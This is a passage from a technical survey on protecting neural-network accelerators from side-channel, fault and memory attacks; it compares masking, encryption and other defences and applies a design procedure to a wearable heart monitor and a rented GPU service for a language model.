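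On small embedded processors, zero-skipping can reveal the input itself. *Leaky Nets* (2021) reports recovering handwritten digits this way, because the background is zero and the strokes aren't. The method doesn't work on general images. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues recommend turning off such optimisations during secure computation. They know of no defence that prevents an attacker from using the amount of data moved to work out how many zeros the data contains.

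*Exploiting the Physical Disparity* reports using power measurements and deliberate faults to recover the keys of every memory and disk encryption scheme it examined, including XTS, the mode TNPU uses.

Counter mode also helps an attacker who measures the chip's power use, because the inputs to AES are the address and version number, neither of which is secret. At 1 GB/s, a chip performs 62.5 million AES operations per second under the same key. An attacker who recovers the key can decrypt the weights in DRAM, so masking only the arithmetic units does little to protect them.

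*Securing Memory Encryption and Authentication Against Side-Channel Attacks Using Unprotected Primitives* describes a remedy that uses each key for at most two different pieces of data. The remedy stores the keys in a tree, which would bring back much of the memory traffic that computed version numbers avoid. A designer could mask the AES engines instead, but this would make them larger.

Masking can also restrict which networks a chip runs. *MaskedNet* needs one-bit weights, and the masked chip by Maji, Banerjee and colleagues needs powers of two. A newer chip from MIT and IBM avoids this restriction. Kochar, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications With Input and Model Security*, describe how it combines three protections:

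- It computes inside the memory array in a way that resists power measurements and needs no random bits.
- It decrypts the weights next to the array, using a lightweight cipher.
- It generates its secret key with circuits that the array already contains.

The main drawback of protection is lower speed for a given area. In *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications*, Ashok (2024) reports 3.01 trillion operations per second per mm² without protection and 0.49 trillion with it, for 4-bit weights and 1-bit inputs. With 8-bit inputs, the figures are 0.67 and 0.061 trillion. The unprotected version is 6 to 11 times as fast for its area. The chip protects against two kinds of eavesdropping, but a designer would have to add protection against glitches.

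### Conflicts that follow from how the defences work

Other conflicts follow from the designs themselves, even without an experiment on the combination.

Dummy traffic must follow the same version-number rules as real traffic. If a chip makes a dummy write of zeros to a region and then writes a real result there under the same version number, the zeros expose the pad, as they would in a half-filled cache block. Writing unchanged data back under the old number would reveal that the write was a dummy. The schedule therefore has to count every dummy write. In GuardNN this happens automatically if each dummy write is a separate instruction.

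Running a network again when a checker's result differs from the network's, as DeepDyve does, makes the response time depend on the input. If 8% of inputs need a second run, an observer can tell from the timing which ones they are. Making every input take as long as two runs would hide this but double the response time.

A fault alarm can help an attacker who measures the chip's power use. If the chip repeats the computation after every alarm, the attacker can trigger alarms repeatedly and collect more measurements of the same input. The chip should use new random shares for each attempt and limit the number of attempts.

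Some defences work well together. Shuffling the order of multiplications within a tile doesn't affect version numbers, because each address still receives the same number of writes. Authentication tags detect both Rowhammer and false data on the bus. In *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems*, Dave, Marchisio and colleagues (2022) recommend looking for such overlaps before adding a separate defence for each threat.

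### A design procedure

Dave and colleagues propose making security and reliability part of the search for a hardware design. Their library of components would list the overheads of both alongside area, energy and delay, so the search wouldn't choose a fast chip whose protection would later add too much overhead. Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues, in *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI*, divide the work into five steps, from secure training to secure inference, and check during the hardware steps that the design still meets its limits.

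Combining these ideas with the conflicts above gives a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the attackers and what each one wants. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues distinguish remote users, people who control privileged software, people who can observe or share the hardware digitally, and people with physical access. The model's owner, the data's owner and the operator may also distrust one another.
2. Profile the network. Record every write, the tile sizes and anything that changes with the input, such as skipped zeros or early exits. Find the weights whose corruption would do the most damage.
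3. Choose protections for these attackers, then check each pair for conflicts. Five protections make ten pairs.
4. Search for the best hardware within the budget, as SecureLoop does, with all protections included. A masked AES engine may be slower than an ordinary one, for instance, which changes the best tile size.
5. Test against an attacker who knows everything except the keys and can repeat measurements, retrain a stolen network and start from a public model. *Double Strike* (2026), which presents an attack on side-channel defences based on approximate computation, is a recent example of why this matters.
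6. Repeat the checks whenever the model, its number format or the software changes.

### A battery-powered heart monitor

Suppose a wearable sensor uses a neural network with 50,000 weights to check each heartbeat for irregularities. Its maker wants to protect the weights from an attacker who buys or steals the device. The wearer wants to keep the readings private and needs the alarms to be correct.

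The weights are powers of two stored in 4 bits each, so they take only 25 KB and fit on the chip. The device then needs no DRAM, so it doesn't need version numbers, padding of memory traffic or an encryption engine as fast as a memory bus. It can store the weights encrypted in flash memory and check a single tag when it starts. An on-chip record of the latest model version would stop a thief from restoring an old version.

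This leaves power measurements and glitches as the main threats. The masked power-of-two chip multiplies the accelerator's energy use by 5.5, so a 14-day battery would last just under 10 days if the accelerator originally used a tenth of the power, as in the earlier example. The MIT and IBM chip is another candidate, but the choice would depend on its energy use per heartbeat. Its low speed for its area hardly matters here, because 10 million operations per second is less than 0.02% of what 1 mm² can do with 8-bit inputs.

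The maker could save energy by running the network only when a simple circuit detects an unusual beat. If that happened for 5% of beats, the masked accelerator would use about a quarter as much energy as an unprotected one that ran for every beat. But each burst of power would then reveal an unusual beat. If someone nearby could measure these bursts, the network should run for every beat. For the same reason, the sensor should send encrypted messages of equal size at regular times, whether or not it has found anything.

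A slow device limits how quickly an attacker can collect measurements. At 70 beats per minute, it performs about 100,000 inferences a day, so collecting 3 million measurements takes a month. A thief could feed it artificial heartbeats at a much higher rate, but the chip can cap its inference rate at the fastest a human heart could beat, which would add almost no overhead.

A cipher-based fault sensor can detect glitches. After an alarm, the monitor should repeat the inference with new random shares and warn the wearer if the fault continues, because switching off could be dangerous. To test the complete device, the maker should give an attacker the design, artificial heartbeats and several weeks to try to break it.

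Updating the network could undo much of this. A network with ordinary 8-bit weights wouldn't run on the power-of-two chip, and one too large for the on-chip memory would need DRAM and the protection DRAM requires. Shafique and colleagues recommend pruning and shorter number formats to keep such networks small. Skipping pruned weights may reveal the weights' positions to a thief through timing, but it is fairly safe for the wearer because those positions don't depend on the readings. Skipping zeros in the intermediate results, however, would expose the readings.

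### A rented data-centre accelerator

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model and rents eight GPUs to serve it. The company wants to protect the model's weights and its customers' prompts from the cloud operator's software and from other tenants.

A commercial confidential GPU system is the obvious choice against this attacker, because building a special accelerator would reduce overhead only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of the encrypted link at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

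The choice is harder if the company also fears the operator's staff. Asad and Grunseid list replay as a kind of tampering the hardware detects, but DDRop showed that an attacker with an interposer can evade this detection. Checks on the machine's location, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes as recent work, would reduce this risk, but the company would still need to trust the staff on site.

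A design like GuardNN would remove the host processor from the trusted hardware, but it would need several changes for language models. The accelerator would have to select each new token and feed it back into the network, because doing this on the host would expose the text. The host must also detect when an answer ends so that it can start the next request, and this would reveal the length of each answer unless all answers were padded to the same length.

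Starting a GuardNN session erases the weights, so the accelerator serves one user at a time. To serve several customers at once, a server would need a separate encryption key for each customer, another for the company, and a record of who owns each page of the key-value cache.

If the company also fears an attacker who can open the GPU's package, the chip must encrypt its memory. Encrypting memory traffic at 3 TB/s would take about 30,000 of the compact engines that Hua and colleagues use in their estimate, which would occupy 94 mm² and draw 117 W. Newer manufacturing processes and pipelined engines would reduce these figures considerably. Masking thousands of floating-point units against power measurements would be much harder, so guarding the building is probably the better defence against that attack.

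The company should also test its service from the outside. It can send the same prompt with different private records attached and compare the response times, as in FeatureBleed. It should repeat this test when it changes the serving software or moves to a mixture-of-experts model. After moving to a mixture-of-experts model, it should also check whether traffic between the GPUs reveals which experts are used.
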